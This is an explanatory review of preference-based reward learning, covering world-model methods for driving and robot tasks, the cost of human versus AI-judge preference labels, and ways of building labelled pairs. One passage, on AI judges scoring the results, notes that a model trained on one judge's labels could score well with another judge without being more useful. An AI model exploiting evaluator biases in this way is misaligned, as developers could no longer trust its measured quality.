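ReQueST runs a separate search for every clip it shows, and the user has to wait for it. When Kazantzidis and colleagues timed this on Car Racing, one 50-step clip took 3 minutes and 14 seconds. MoP-RL avoids the extra search because its planner already simulates many futures. The planner simulates a batch of action sequences, scores them with the current reward model, and generates the next batch around the best ones. After several rounds, the agent takes the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again.

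Ordinary planning would discard all these candidates, but MoP-RL saves some from every round and uses information gain to choose which pairs to show the user. Early rounds supply varied and often bad behaviour. The last round supplies behaviour the reward model currently scores highly, so the user can correct the model if it is wrong. Pairs drawn only from the last round might be too similar for a person to compare reliably.

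In a simple maze, with 60 comparisons, MoP-RL reached the goal in every test after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE, a method without a world model, needed 200. However, MoP-RL had already used 1,000 runs to build its world model, and PEBBLE had used 150 for exploration. For a single user, MoP-RL therefore needed more real runs in total, 1,030 compared with PEBBLE's 350.

If both methods can reuse their preparation for n users, the totals are 1,000 + 30n for MoP-RL and 150 + 200n for PEBBLE. The totals are equal at five users, and MoP-RL's is lower for more than five. In a harder version of the maze, where the agent saw only images, the world model was worth having even for one user. MoP-RL succeeded 25% of the time after 2,800 runs in all, or 69% with ten imperfect demonstrations, while PEBBLE never succeeded, even after 8,300 runs.

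A script that made no mistakes supplied all the labels, and it skipped pairs that were too close to call. Liu and colleagues did not test the method with several users, so the break-even point of five users is only a projection from one maze.

### Playing inside the simulator

Kazantzidis and colleagues' method, DROPJ, gets its clips from a person instead of a planner. A user plays the game inside the world model, exploring widely and deliberately driving off the road. Ten episodes of about 30 seconds each were enough for Car Racing. The program then cuts short clips from this footage, pairs them at random and presents the pairs for comparison.

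The researchers also tested a version that used ReQueST's labels on clips from play, to separate the effect of playing from that of comparing. The table shows how long each method took to produce its best model.

| Method | Time spent labelling | Time spent producing clips |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 102 minutes | 242 minutes of computing |
| ReQueST's labels, clips from play | 61 minutes | 5 minutes of play |
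| Comparisons, clips from play | 62 minutes | 5 minutes of play |
| Comparisons with reasons (DROPJ) | 66 minutes | 5 minutes of play |

ReQueST reached its highest score with fewer labels, after 145 minutes of computing, but needed the full 242 minutes to combine a high score with safer driving. The clips from play were also more varied than ReQueST's. With the same kind of label, they led to better driving at every number of labels, although for the best models the evidence of a difference was weak (p = 0.06). Switching from labels to comparisons gave a clearer improvement for the same labelling time.

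The "reasons" in DROPJ concern safety. The user first says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, it is automatically preferred, and the reward model's target is a 100% chance of preferring it. If both are safe, the user picks the better one, and the target is only 75%. If both are unsafe, the target is 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% target corresponds to a reward difference of 1.1, while training towards a 100% target keeps increasing the difference. When the reward model is undecided, the gradient towards a 100% target is also twice as large as the gradient towards a 75% target. Safety therefore counts for more than speed. The safety questions add about half a second of labelling time per comparison.

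*Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* (2026), the conference version of the study, reports scores for a car that earned 10 points for each new patch of track and lost 1 for each step on the grass. With plain comparisons, the car scored 2,423 and spent 6.3% of its steps on the grass. With reasons, it scored 2,097 and spent almost none there, because it slowed down for bends. Standard reinforcement learning with access to the true score reached about 2,800. A city might reasonably accept the loss of speed, though a racing team would probably prefer the plain comparisons.

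Reasons help only if the answers about safety are right. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers on pairs where both cars stayed on the road, DROPJ lost some of its score but still kept off the grass. On pairs with an unsafe clip, its performance held up somewhat with 10% of the answers corrupted and collapsed beyond 15%.

Human disagreement stayed well below that level. One person supplied the main set of answers, and a second labelled the same 600 pairs as a check. Where both gave an answer, they disagreed on 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. A car trained on the second person's answers scored 2,086 and also stayed off the grass. This is encouraging, but the sample was only two people, and both understood the instructions well. Both also skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, partly because of garbled images and unclear cases, so some of their time was wasted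 on imperfect footage.

DROPJ's generator took much less work to build than the one for the apple arena. If recording an episode took as long as playing one in the simulator, the 600 recordings would take five hours. Adding the 71 minutes of play and labelling brings the total to just over six hours for one task. If ten tasks shared a world model, the total would be 1.7 hours per task. Training the world model took about 10 hours on one graphics processor.

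Even 600 recordings may have been more than the task needed. With only 25, the world model could barely reproduce bends, but DROPJ's car still drove nearly as well as before. With 10, the car could hardly drive. Even a quite poor simulator is apparently enough for learning a simple goal such as staying on the road.

The researchers used more of every resource on a more complicated road with potholes and other cars. They used 800 recordings, 42 hours of computing, 30 minutes of play and 1,500 comparisons, which would take nearly four hours to answer. The car's average score was slightly below 2,000, and it still hit some obstacles. When collisions with cars were given less weight, the car also hit more potholes, because the collisions pushed it into them.

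### Asking only about what happened

*UBP2* also learns a world model but never shows its output to the user. The agent plans with the model, acts in the real environment, and stores the resulting runs. The learner then selects pairs of clips from these runs, and the user judges which is better. Each comparison still takes E + H, but the runs also provide the training data for the world model, so it needs no separate recordings.

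The planner adds an uncertainty bonus to the predicted reward, so the agent explores where its models are uncertain. The learner also favours pairs that the reward model is uncertain about. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or using a hammer, UBP2's success rate averaged 76% over the course of training. Two methods without a world model averaged about 61%. A version of UBP2 with the world model but without either use of uncertainty averaged 63%.

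On these tasks, the world model alone added little, and most of the gain came from using it to decide what to try and what to ask. Removing only the special choice of pairs reduced the average to 69%. Each task used between 500 and 10,000 comparisons, and all the answers were simulated. The advantage may also be smaller when the agent sees only images. In one such test, with a simulated running animal, the methods without a world model did better.

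A user who is shown only real behaviour never sees false footage. If UBP2's world model wrongly predicts that a car will grip the road, the user sees the car skid, and the recording helps to correct the model. In ReQueST or DROPJ, the same error can persist until the agent acts on it, unless someone corrects the world model first, as *RENEW* (2026) attempts to do using people's preferences.

UBP2's protection requires the skid to happen. Its planner seeks unfamiliar situations, which in the apple arena could include the edge of the cliff. Penalising uncertainty instead of rewarding it does not make the agent reliably cautious. When the researchers tried this after training, success at opening a drawer fell from 78% to 31%. They suspect that the uncertainty estimates help with exploration but do not reliably measure risk.

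## What does a fixed budget buy when an AI judge replaces human labellers?

Chatbot answers are already cheap to produce, so developers who want to save money on comparing them try to replace human labellers with an AI judge.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran an early test of whether an AI judge can replace human labellers. They took existing human comparisons for three tasks (summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation) and had a large language model, PaLM 2 L, label the same pairs. They showed it each pair in both orders, because such models tend to favour an answer because of its position. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, optimised a small language model against each, and asked people to rate the results.

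People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to the starting model's summaries 71% of the time, against 73% for the model trained on human labels. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between AI and human labels was statistically significant. For harmless conversation, people judged 88% of answers harmless when the model was trained on AI labels, against 76% with human labels.

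This experiment used the same number of labels of each kind, so it compared their value per label, but a developer with a fixed budget needs to compare their value per dollar. Lee and colleagues priced an AI label at $0.06 and a human one at $0.67, and later estimates put the two much further apart. If a human comparison costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones. At those prices, synthetic data could be the better purchase even if each human label were much more useful. Human labels could still be the better purchase if the synthetic data stopped helping long before the money ran out.

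### The same money, two kinds of data

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at equal budgets. They trained three open language models with seven or eight billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts. For each task, they spent $100, $200, $300, $400 or $1,000 on each type of data. They also tested a $13,000 budget for human data only, enough for 10,000 pairs.

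The human comparisons came from public datasets. The main one for helpfulness was HelpSteer3 (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*), in which people compare chatbot answers under written guidelines. The other helpfulness datasets were one from the AI company Anthropic and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), in which preferences are inferred from Reddit scores. The summarisation data came from TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

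To make the synthetic pairs, the researchers gave an eight-billion-parameter generator a randomly chosen persona and had it write a message that person might send. For helpfulness, it wrote both sides of a conversation of up to three turns, with two versions of the last answer. For summarisation, it wrote a Reddit-style post and two summaries. The generator often repeated a few stock phrases whatever the persona, so the researchers discarded conversations containing them. This and other filters removed about half of the helpfulness conversations. A 32-billion-parameter judge then compared each pair 32 times, with the two candidates in random order, and the majority verdict became the label.

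None of these runs trained a separate reward model. Each language model first learned to imitate the preferred answers, and then went through *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts the language model itself until it predicts the comparisons. When A is the preferred answer, the loss is

−log σ(β(m(A) − m(B))), where m(X) = log(π(X) / π₀(X))

Here σ is the logistic function, π(X) is the probability of answer X under the model being trained, and π₀(X) is its probability before DPO began. This is the Bradley–Terry loss from the first section, with βm in place of the reward. The study set β to 0.1, so if m(A) exceeds m(B) by 10, the predicted chance of preferring A to B is 73%. Because of the imitation stage, each pair supplies an example of a good answer as well as a judgement.

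### Paying for 32 opinions

A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, at commercial rates for running the models. At $1.30 per human pair, the price of one human pair buys about 130 synthetic pairs for helpfulness or 67 for summarisation. Nearly all of the synthetic cost came from judging.

| | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the items | $15.56 | $12.64 |
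| Judging them | $1,052.67 | $2,111.78 |
| Judging as a share of the total | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| Pairs in the final dataset | 105,128 | 109,639 |

A single vote matched the majority 92% of the time on helpfulness and 88% on summarisation. Labelling a helpfulness pair with one vote would have cost about $0.0005, a twentieth of the actual price, and about 8% of the labels would have been different.

Reward models can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy. Most of the judging budget may therefore have bought very little, and extra votes from the same judge do not correct its biases.

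### How the returns diminish

Banerjee and colleagues scored each trained model by its *win rate*, the share of 2,048 test prompts on which another AI judge preferred its answer to a reference answer. All three models made most of their gains in helpfulness with the first few hundred dollars of synthetic data. Beyond that, Llama and Qwen levelled off, and Olmo's win rate fell from 0.876 to 0.794 at the $1,000 tier.

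With HelpSteer3, the models stayed close to their starting point at every budget up to $1,000, which buys at most 769 human pairs. At $13,000, Llama and Qwen did better than they had with any amount of synthetic data, but Olmo did worse than its best synthetic result. The researchers tried no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so HelpSteer3 could have overtaken synthetic data for Llama and Qwen anywhere in that range.

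On summarisation, most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first $100. Olmo and Llama started with almost no ability to summarise, and human comparisons barely helped them until the budget reached $13,000. Even at that budget, no model matched its best result with synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 0.59 with human data and 0.72 with synthetic data.

These results also let us compare roughly equal numbers of pairs, because $13,000 buys 10,000 human pairs and $100 buys about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness pairs. For Llama and Qwen, 10,000 human pairs from HelpSteer3 beat any number of synthetic ones, so synthetic data won at the lower budgets because it was cheaper. In summarisation, it seems to have won on quality as well, since Qwen scored lower with 12,000 human pairs than with a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data (somewhere between 10,000 and 20,000 pairs).

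Banerjee and colleagues attribute the ceiling on synthetic data to its quality. One small generator wrote every example and one judge labelled them all, so further pairs probably added less and less new information. Splitting a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic pairs did not raise the ceiling either.

### When training makes a model worse

Qwen could already summarise before any training, and a small amount of human data damaged this ability.

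| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.41 |
| 76 | $100 | 0.33 |
| 230 | $300 | 0.20 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 0.42 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 0.53 |

Returning Qwen to its starting level cost about $7,800. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset can disturb an existing skill before there is enough data to improve it, and that this did not happen to Olmo and Llama because they had no such skill to lose. A developer who ran a pilot with a few hundred labels might conclude that human data was harmful and give up too early.

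Too much synthetic data did a different kind of damage, and an easy way to check for it is to count the answers that stop mid-sentence. As Olmo's helpfulness win rate fell at the $1,000 tier, the share of such answers rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Llama's summaries also got worse as the share that stopped mid-sentence rose from 1.6% to 8.1%. Across the synthetic-data runs, whenever the win rate changed by more than one percentage point, this share moved in the opposite direction.

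Measuring the share of summaries that end in mid-sentence takes only a fixed set of prompts and no judge, so a developer can do it at every checkpoint and run a full evaluation when the share jumps. A steady share doesn't prove that further training is safe. The share is also not a useful warning for models trained on the human summaries, which often lack a final full stop, because those models did not lose more often when they ended in mid-sentence.

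### Can an AI judge mark the exam?

AI judges may share preferences that people don't have. If so, a model trained on one judge's labels could score well with another judge without being any more useful. Banerjee and colleagues used different models for labelling (Qwen-3-32B) and scoring (gpt-oss-20b), which reduces this risk but does not remove it. As a check, two of the authors judged 50 of the scored comparisons for each task.

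| Agreement between | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| The two authors | 80% | 60% |
| One author and the scoring judge | 72% | 78% |
| The other author and the scoring judge | 76% | 66% |
| The scoring judge and a second AI judge | 84% | 66% |

The scoring judge agreed with each author roughly as often as the authors agreed with each other. But with only 50 comparisons, a measured agreement of 72% is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 83%. The percentages also don't show whether the judge tended to favour synthetic-trained models when it disagreed with the authors.

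The check is weakest for summarisation, where synthetic data had its clearest advantage. The authors agreed with each other on only 60% of those pairs, and random choices would agree on about half. The second AI judge did not agree with the first much more often than that.

The scoring instructions may have influenced the summarisation result too. They required summaries to be brief and cleanly formatted before accuracy and coverage counted, and gave no credit for sounding human. Models trained on synthetic summaries wrote an average of 92 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 213 for models trained on human comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the synthetic-trained models won with shorter answers, which counts against length as the explanation for their success. This argument is good for helpfulness, because AI judges tend to favour long answers, but much weaker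 for summaries, where the instructions favoured short ones.

Synthetic data also had the advantage of resembling the test. The researchers showed the generator a conversation from Anthropic's dataset as an example of the format and length to follow, filtered the results to match that dataset's lengths, and tested on prompts from the same dataset. HelpSteer3's examples were nearly six times as long on average. But Anthropic's human comparisons, which resembled the test most closely, led to worse models than HelpSteer3 did, so resemblance to the test can't fully explain the results.

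Lee and colleagues' result is somewhat reassuring because AI labels still worked well when people did the scoring. But their AI judge labelled existing answers, so the result supports using AI labels more than it supports using conversations generated entirely by a small model.

### A small generator and a borrowed price

Developers in late 2026 can use much stronger generators than an eight-billion-parameter model. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger generator might reach a higher ceiling, or the same ceiling at a different cost. A better judge could also help. When Lee and colleagues tried three sizes of PaLM 2 as the judge, agreement with human labels on summaries rose from 63% for the smallest to 78% for the largest. The final models differed less, with people preferring the one trained on the smallest judge's labels to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with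 71% for the largest.

HelpSteer3's answers came from stronger models. Wang and colleagues collected them from 17 language models, the largest with 340 billion parameters, and people only judged them. Training began by imitating the preferred answers, so HelpSteer3's lead at $13,000 may reflect better answers as well as better judgement. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give the HelpSteer3 answers to an AI judge and train on its labels instead of the human ones.

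The $1.30 price comes from a different kind of task. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 to try to provoke harmful answers from chatbots. They collected between 39,000 and 45,000 conversations, depending on the count, which gives $1.30 to $1.55 each. Banerjee and colleagues redrew their curves with prices from $1.00 to $1.60, and their conclusions did not change.

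Careful labels probably cost more than the estimated $1.30 per pair. Lambert's textbook chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation* puts the price of a human comparison at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each HelpSteer3 pair and write a short justification. At $1.30 per person, each pair would cost $3.90 to $6.50, and 10,000 pairs would cost $39,000 to $65,000. If the price fell to a tenth of the estimate, 10,000 pairs would still cost $1,300, several times what synthetic data needed to approach its peak. Synthetic data would therefore still lead at small budgets at any likely price, but the budget at which human data overtakes it on helpfulness could be several times higher than $13,000.

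### Human labels of very different worth

All three models did worse after training on SHP than before, even though its preferences come from people. The dataset counts a Reddit comment as better than another on the same post if it was written later and still got a higher score. A comment's score also depends on humour, visibility and the community's habits. Because the comments are forum posts, a model that imitates them sounds less like an assistant.

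Banerjee and colleagues tried restricting SHP to four question-and-answer forums, keeping only pairs with a large difference in score, and taking one pair per post, but none of this closed the gap. Lee and colleagues had also tried SHP and found no meaningful improvement with either human or AI labels once they corrected for length.

HelpSteer3 shows how much work can go into a human label. Its annotators followed guidelines, could search the internet to check facts, and were not allowed to use language models. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, and code questions to people with software engineering experience. For each pair of responses, Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed best, and discarded the pair if even those were far apart.

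Agreement in the final dataset is very high (0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), partly because of this filtering. Such filtering can also do harm, as it did in Metcalf and colleagues' walking experiment.

The labels may depend partly on which contractor collected them. Annotators from one contractor tended to call an answer clearly better, while those from another, who worked on languages other than English, more often called it slightly better. Wang and colleagues think the first contractor may have trained its annotators to give firm verdicts, but easier questions in the other languages could also explain the difference.

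The choice of dataset can matter more than its size. In Shen and colleagues' tests, reward models trained on 10,000 comparisons from a safety dataset scored higher on a standard benchmark than those trained on 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. Training on more of the same dataset often didn't improve the score and sometimes lowered it.

### Paying for attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a mathematical reason why the number of labels is a poor measure of what they are worth. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a person chooses A over B are

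η + aΔ

Δ is the difference in reward that the person would find after full consideration, and a is the attention they give to that difference. η is a default, such as a leaning towards confident or familiar answers. When the choices split evenly and there is no default, the answers may be equally good (Δ is near zero), or one may be much better in a way that nobody noticed (a is near zero). The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

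Suppose the learner knows that the two answers differ by δ and wants to find out which is better, with at most a 5% chance of error. With no default, the number of labels it needs is at least

3.24 / (a²δ²)

For δ = 1, this is at least 4 labels at full attention (a = 1) and at least 324 at a tenth of that (a = 0.1). At $1.30 each, the minimum cost is about $5 for careful labels and $421 for careless ones. On these figures, a developer could pay a careful annotator $100 per label and still spend less than on careless labels. The general version of the result covers learners that choose their questions as they go. The total information that annotators' attention puts into the labels limits what these learners can recover, so choosing questions well can't make up for annotators who give the task very little attention.

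Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking that more data will not correct. In Xing's example, A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst. B is obviously better than C, but A's merits are hard to see. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A, because B's large margin over C raises its score by more than its small loss to A lowers it.

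If all three comparisons followed a single set of scores, A's lead over C in log-odds would equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Xing looked for violations of this rule in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. Inconsistent cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in about 15,000 votes, against 2.5% expected from chance alone (p = 0.008). The excess is real but small, and inattention may not be the cause. Combining votes from many people on many kinds of question can create cycles even if everyone pays full attention.

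Paying more for human labels doesn't guarantee more careful labelling. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes labelling orders worth 5 million yuan that pass through several layers of subcontractors, until the price per item falls to 1.5–3 yuan. The subcontractors label the first 5% carefully and pad out the rest, so a buyer who inspects only the first batch would see good work. The same site's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that model developers now train with and without purchased data to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess.

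### Do leading laboratories still pay people?

AI laboratories still buy large amounts of human-labelled data, although published figures rarely separate preference labels from other work. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data despite having the strongest models. Lambert writes that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that synthetic preferences do about as well. He recommends starting with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human feedback eventually.

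The revenue of the companies that supply this work supports the same conclusion. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Surge AI had passed $1 billion in annual revenue. 茄子 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* that Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and evaluate models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of large general-purpose models. Surge's revenue is the more relevant evidence because the article describes Surge as a specialist in human feedback and expert preferences, while Mercor's revenue covers many other kinds of expert work.

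Banerjee and colleagues' curves suggest why a laboratory would keep paying for real data. Synthetic data is the better buy on a budget of a few hundred dollars, but a company that spends millions is well past the point where more of it helps. For that company, the quality of the best available data matters much more than the price per preference pair. This reasoning extrapolates from results on small models to much larger ones, which nobody has tested in the same way.

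Laboratories are also changing the kind of judgement they buy. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertised rates at which $1.30 would buy about 12 seconds of a lawyer's time. Few developers would pay those rates for someone to click the better of two answers. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. On one Mercor project, hundreds of people wrote questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria, and each task took hours. Rating work still exists, and one of the same workers later had a job assessing chatbot conversations for tone and obedience to instructions.

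Written criteria spread the cost of human work over many labels, because an AI judge can apply one list of criteria to any number of answers to the same question. If a lawyer who charges $400 an hour spends two hours on the list, the lawyer's time costs 80 cents per verdict over 1,000 verdicts and less than a cent per verdict over 100,000.

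## Can pairs be built so that the better one is known in advance?

In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the cost of a synthetic pair came from judging it. *Labelling by construction* avoids that cost because the instruction to make one item better or worse also provides the label.

A pair's label is right only if a person would rank the two items in the intended order. *BabelJudge* (2026), which tests AI judges on deliberately damaged answers, states that the damage must strictly lower quality. Suppose a generator makes an answer less complete by deleting two paragraphs. A reader who found the original long-winded would prefer the shorter version, but the label would still mark the original as better.

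Researchers have built such pairs in several ways. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, trained an agent to imitate demonstrations and added random noise to its actions, assuming that more noise meant worse behaviour. This is usually true, although noise could also free a stuck robot. *RLCD* (2023) gives a language model two opposed prompts, for example one that encourages harmless answers and one that discourages them, and labels the first prompt's output as better. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, preferred the answer from the larger of two models. They paired answers from a three-billion-parameter model with answers from a model half that size, and used the pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter model. The trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model whose preference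 labels had cost about $10,000.

A model trained on constructed pairs learns whatever distinguishes the two items. When Geng and colleagues taught a model to prefer answers with three bold headings to answers with two, its average number of headings rose from 5.9 to 81. It can learn unintended differences in the same way. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well a habit of style predicts the label when the same two models write every pair. If the habit appears in a fraction p of the "better" answers and q of the "worse" ones, the accuracy is

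1/2 + |p − q|/2

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, a learner can pick the answer labeled better 75% of the time from the bullet points alone. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not help. In experiments, such pairs lowered a small model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while pairs from many models, ranked by an AI judge, raised it by 4.8.

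### Moving a pair without changing its order

LENS, which Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, introduced, starts with pairs that people have already ranked. It makes new pairs by moving both items slightly, and it does this to numbers that represent the responses instead of to their text:

1. A language model reads each prompt and response. LENS keeps the resulting numbers from the model's last layer, called an *embedding*.
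2. A *variational autoencoder* learns to compress each embedding into a small cloud of points in a 16-dimensional *latent space*, and to rebuild the embedding from points in the cloud. Part of its training pushes the clouds for preferred and rejected responses apart.
3. LENS adds random noise to the points and keeps the most probable results.
4. The autoencoder decodes these points into new embeddings. Each one inherits the label "preferred" or "rejected" from the response it came from.
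5. A small network, the reward model, learns to score embeddings from the original and new pairs together.

Because LENS writes no text, it is cheap to run, but nobody can read a new pair to check its order. Tao and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee instead. Their first theorem assumes that the autoencoder rebuilds every embedding with an error of at most ε. It proves that, with high probability,

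new margin ≥ old margin − O(σ√d) − O(ε)

The margin is the reward of the preferred item minus that of the rejected one, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and d is the number of latent dimensions. The O(...) terms omit constants whose values are unknown. With d = 16, σ√d is 0.4 when σ = 0.1 and 4 when σ = 1. A pair with a large margin therefore keeps its order under small changes, but a close pair may flip. The rewards in the theorem come from the best reward model of this kind that the original data could support, so the theorem does not rule out cases where that model disagrees with people.

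A new pair that keeps the original order isn't necessarily useful. With no noise and perfect reconstruction, every new pair keeps the order but is just a copy of the original. In the experiments, a noise level of σ = 0.1 worked better than much less or much more noise.

The second theorem assumes that there are enough original pairs and that the reconstruction error shrinks as their number grows. Under those conditions, a large enough synthetic dataset brings the reward model closer to the best possible one than the original pairs alone would. The improvement comes from the larger sample, but the theorem does not quantify it.

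To test LENS, Tao and colleagues took 1,000 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's dataset and 1,000 from TL;DR, then expanded each set to two, four and eight times its size. They compared LENS with text generation, in which a language model wrote new responses and an existing reward model ranked them. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of 16 responses to each test prompt, and a separate reward model scored the picks.

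| Size of training set | Anthropic, text | Anthropic, LENS | TL;DR, text | TL;DR, LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 pairs | 1.49 | 1.43 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 2× | 1.57 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 1.25 |
| 4× | 1.78 | 1.94 | 0.97 | 1.44 |
| 8× | 1.93 | 2.20 | 1.23 | 1.48 |

The text figures are for the strongest text method at eight times the original size. Its generator had eight billion parameters and took 3.6 hours to make the largest Anthropic set, while the LENS generator had half a million parameters and took 12 minutes. LENS still needs the large language model to compute embeddings, both for training and whenever the reward model scores a response. Adding noise directly to the embeddings barely helped, so the autoencoder must have learned something about which changes are plausible.

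LENS computes every new pair from the original pairs and random noise, so the new pairs contain no new information about what people want. The method adds the assumption that responses with similar embeddings should get similar scores, which can keep a reward model from overfitting to 1,000 pairs. But if those pairs don't show whether people prefer a cautious answer to a medical question, LENS can't supply that preference.

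### Choosing the label first

A language model that writes new text can draw on knowledge that the original labels do not contain. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a model write one response to a prompt, then chose a label for the second response, either better or worse. The model wrote the second response using the first response, the chosen label, and a list of qualities such as relevance and completeness. For example, it might be asked to write a summary with worse coverage and accuracy than the first.

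RMBoost's labels are more likely to be right than those an AI judge gives to two ordinary responses. However, ordinary responses are typical of the model, while RMBoost's second response is a deliberate rewrite that the model might never produce in normal use.

The table shows how often a small reward model, Gemini-Nano-1, agreed with the recorded preference on held-out pairs. The real training sets contained about 15,000 pairs for long answers to questions and 93,000 for summaries.

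| Training data | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | 63.7% | 74.6% |
| RMBoost pairs | 61.3% | 71.5% |
| Real pairs + pairs labelled by an AI judge | 61.3% | 73.8% |
| Real pairs + pairs from opposed prompts (RLCD) | 64.1% | 76.6% |
| Real pairs + RMBoost pairs | 68.0% | 77.3% |

Training on RMBoost's pairs alone worked less well than training on real pairs, but adding them to real pairs helped. The gains were smaller for Gemini-Nano-2, a larger reward model, which improved by 0.8 points on questions and 2.3 on summaries.

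When Shen and colleagues replaced the list of qualities with a plain request for a "good" or "bad" response, accuracy on questions fell to 63.7%, the same as with real pairs alone. Much of RMBoost's gain on questions therefore seems to have come from the list, which a person had to write. The researchers acknowledge that whoever writes the prompt must know all the relevant criteria. The full method also used an AI judge to filter out poor pairs, but removing this step lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on questions and not at all on summaries.

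Rewriting an answer to change one quality can accidentally change others, such as when a more accurate answer is also longer. To counter this, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, reuse pairs of answers with an unrelated question and label them as ties. Neither answer is useful for the new question, so a reward model that still prefers the longer one is penalized. Training on these ties, together with pairs that improve or worsen one quality at a time, raised average accuracy on a standard benchmark by up to 5.4%.

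### Which step made the difference?

A comparison between two robot trajectories shows which was better overall, but not which step made it better. In *PRIMT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to isolate that step by editing the preferred trajectory.

Their method also helps at the start of training, when a robot can only flail and its trajectories are all about equally useless. A language model writes a plan for the task, turns it into code and runs the code from various starting positions. The resulting trajectories need only differ enough from flailing for an AI judge to form a preference, even if they aren't good. An earlier method, in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024), assumed that its model's rewritten trajectories were always better than the originals. Wang and colleagues blame this assumption for that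 method's slow early learning on complicated tasks, where language models struggle to write a good trajectory as a list of numbers.

Later, whenever the AI judge clearly prefers one trajectory, a language model picks a step that seems to have decided the preference and makes it slightly worse, for example by delaying the gripper. It smooths the steps on either side and leaves the rest unchanged. The learner keeps the edited trajectory only if the judge also rates it as worse.

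At the edited step, the learner applies the Bradley–Terry loss to that step's rewards alone, which pushes the original's reward above the edited version's. At every other step, it penalises any difference between the two rewards. This trains the reward model to place the difference at the edited step instead of spreading it across the whole trajectory.

However, the edit does not rerun the simulator. If the gripper closes too late, the block should stay on the table, but the later steps of the edited trajectory may still show it in the air.

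Wang and colleagues tested PRIMT on eight simulated tasks, including walking, opening a door and inserting a peg. It outperformed four methods that also got their labels from large pretrained models. It was competitive with labels from a script that knew the true reward, and beat them on two tasks. The researchers then removed parts of the method on two of the tasks:

- Without the trajectories written in advance, the robot learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good.
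- Without the edited trajectories, its final performance was much worse. Keeping the edits but removing their special loss also did substantial harm.
- Without the procedure that reconciles verdicts from a language model and a vision model, performance dropped severely, so PRIMT's success does not come from constructed trajectories alone.

PRIMT starts with no human labels, so it relies on a language model, GPT-4o, to determine what matters. GPT-4o both proposes and checks each edit, so an error about the task could go undetected.

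A simulator can supply a different kind of information, because it calculates the consequences of a mistake. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) replayed a successful demonstration in simulation and caused a mistake at one stage, such as making the robot drop the object early. A program gave 0.2 points for each of five milestones the robot reached in order. The researchers kept a failure only if it received the same score in two different simulators.

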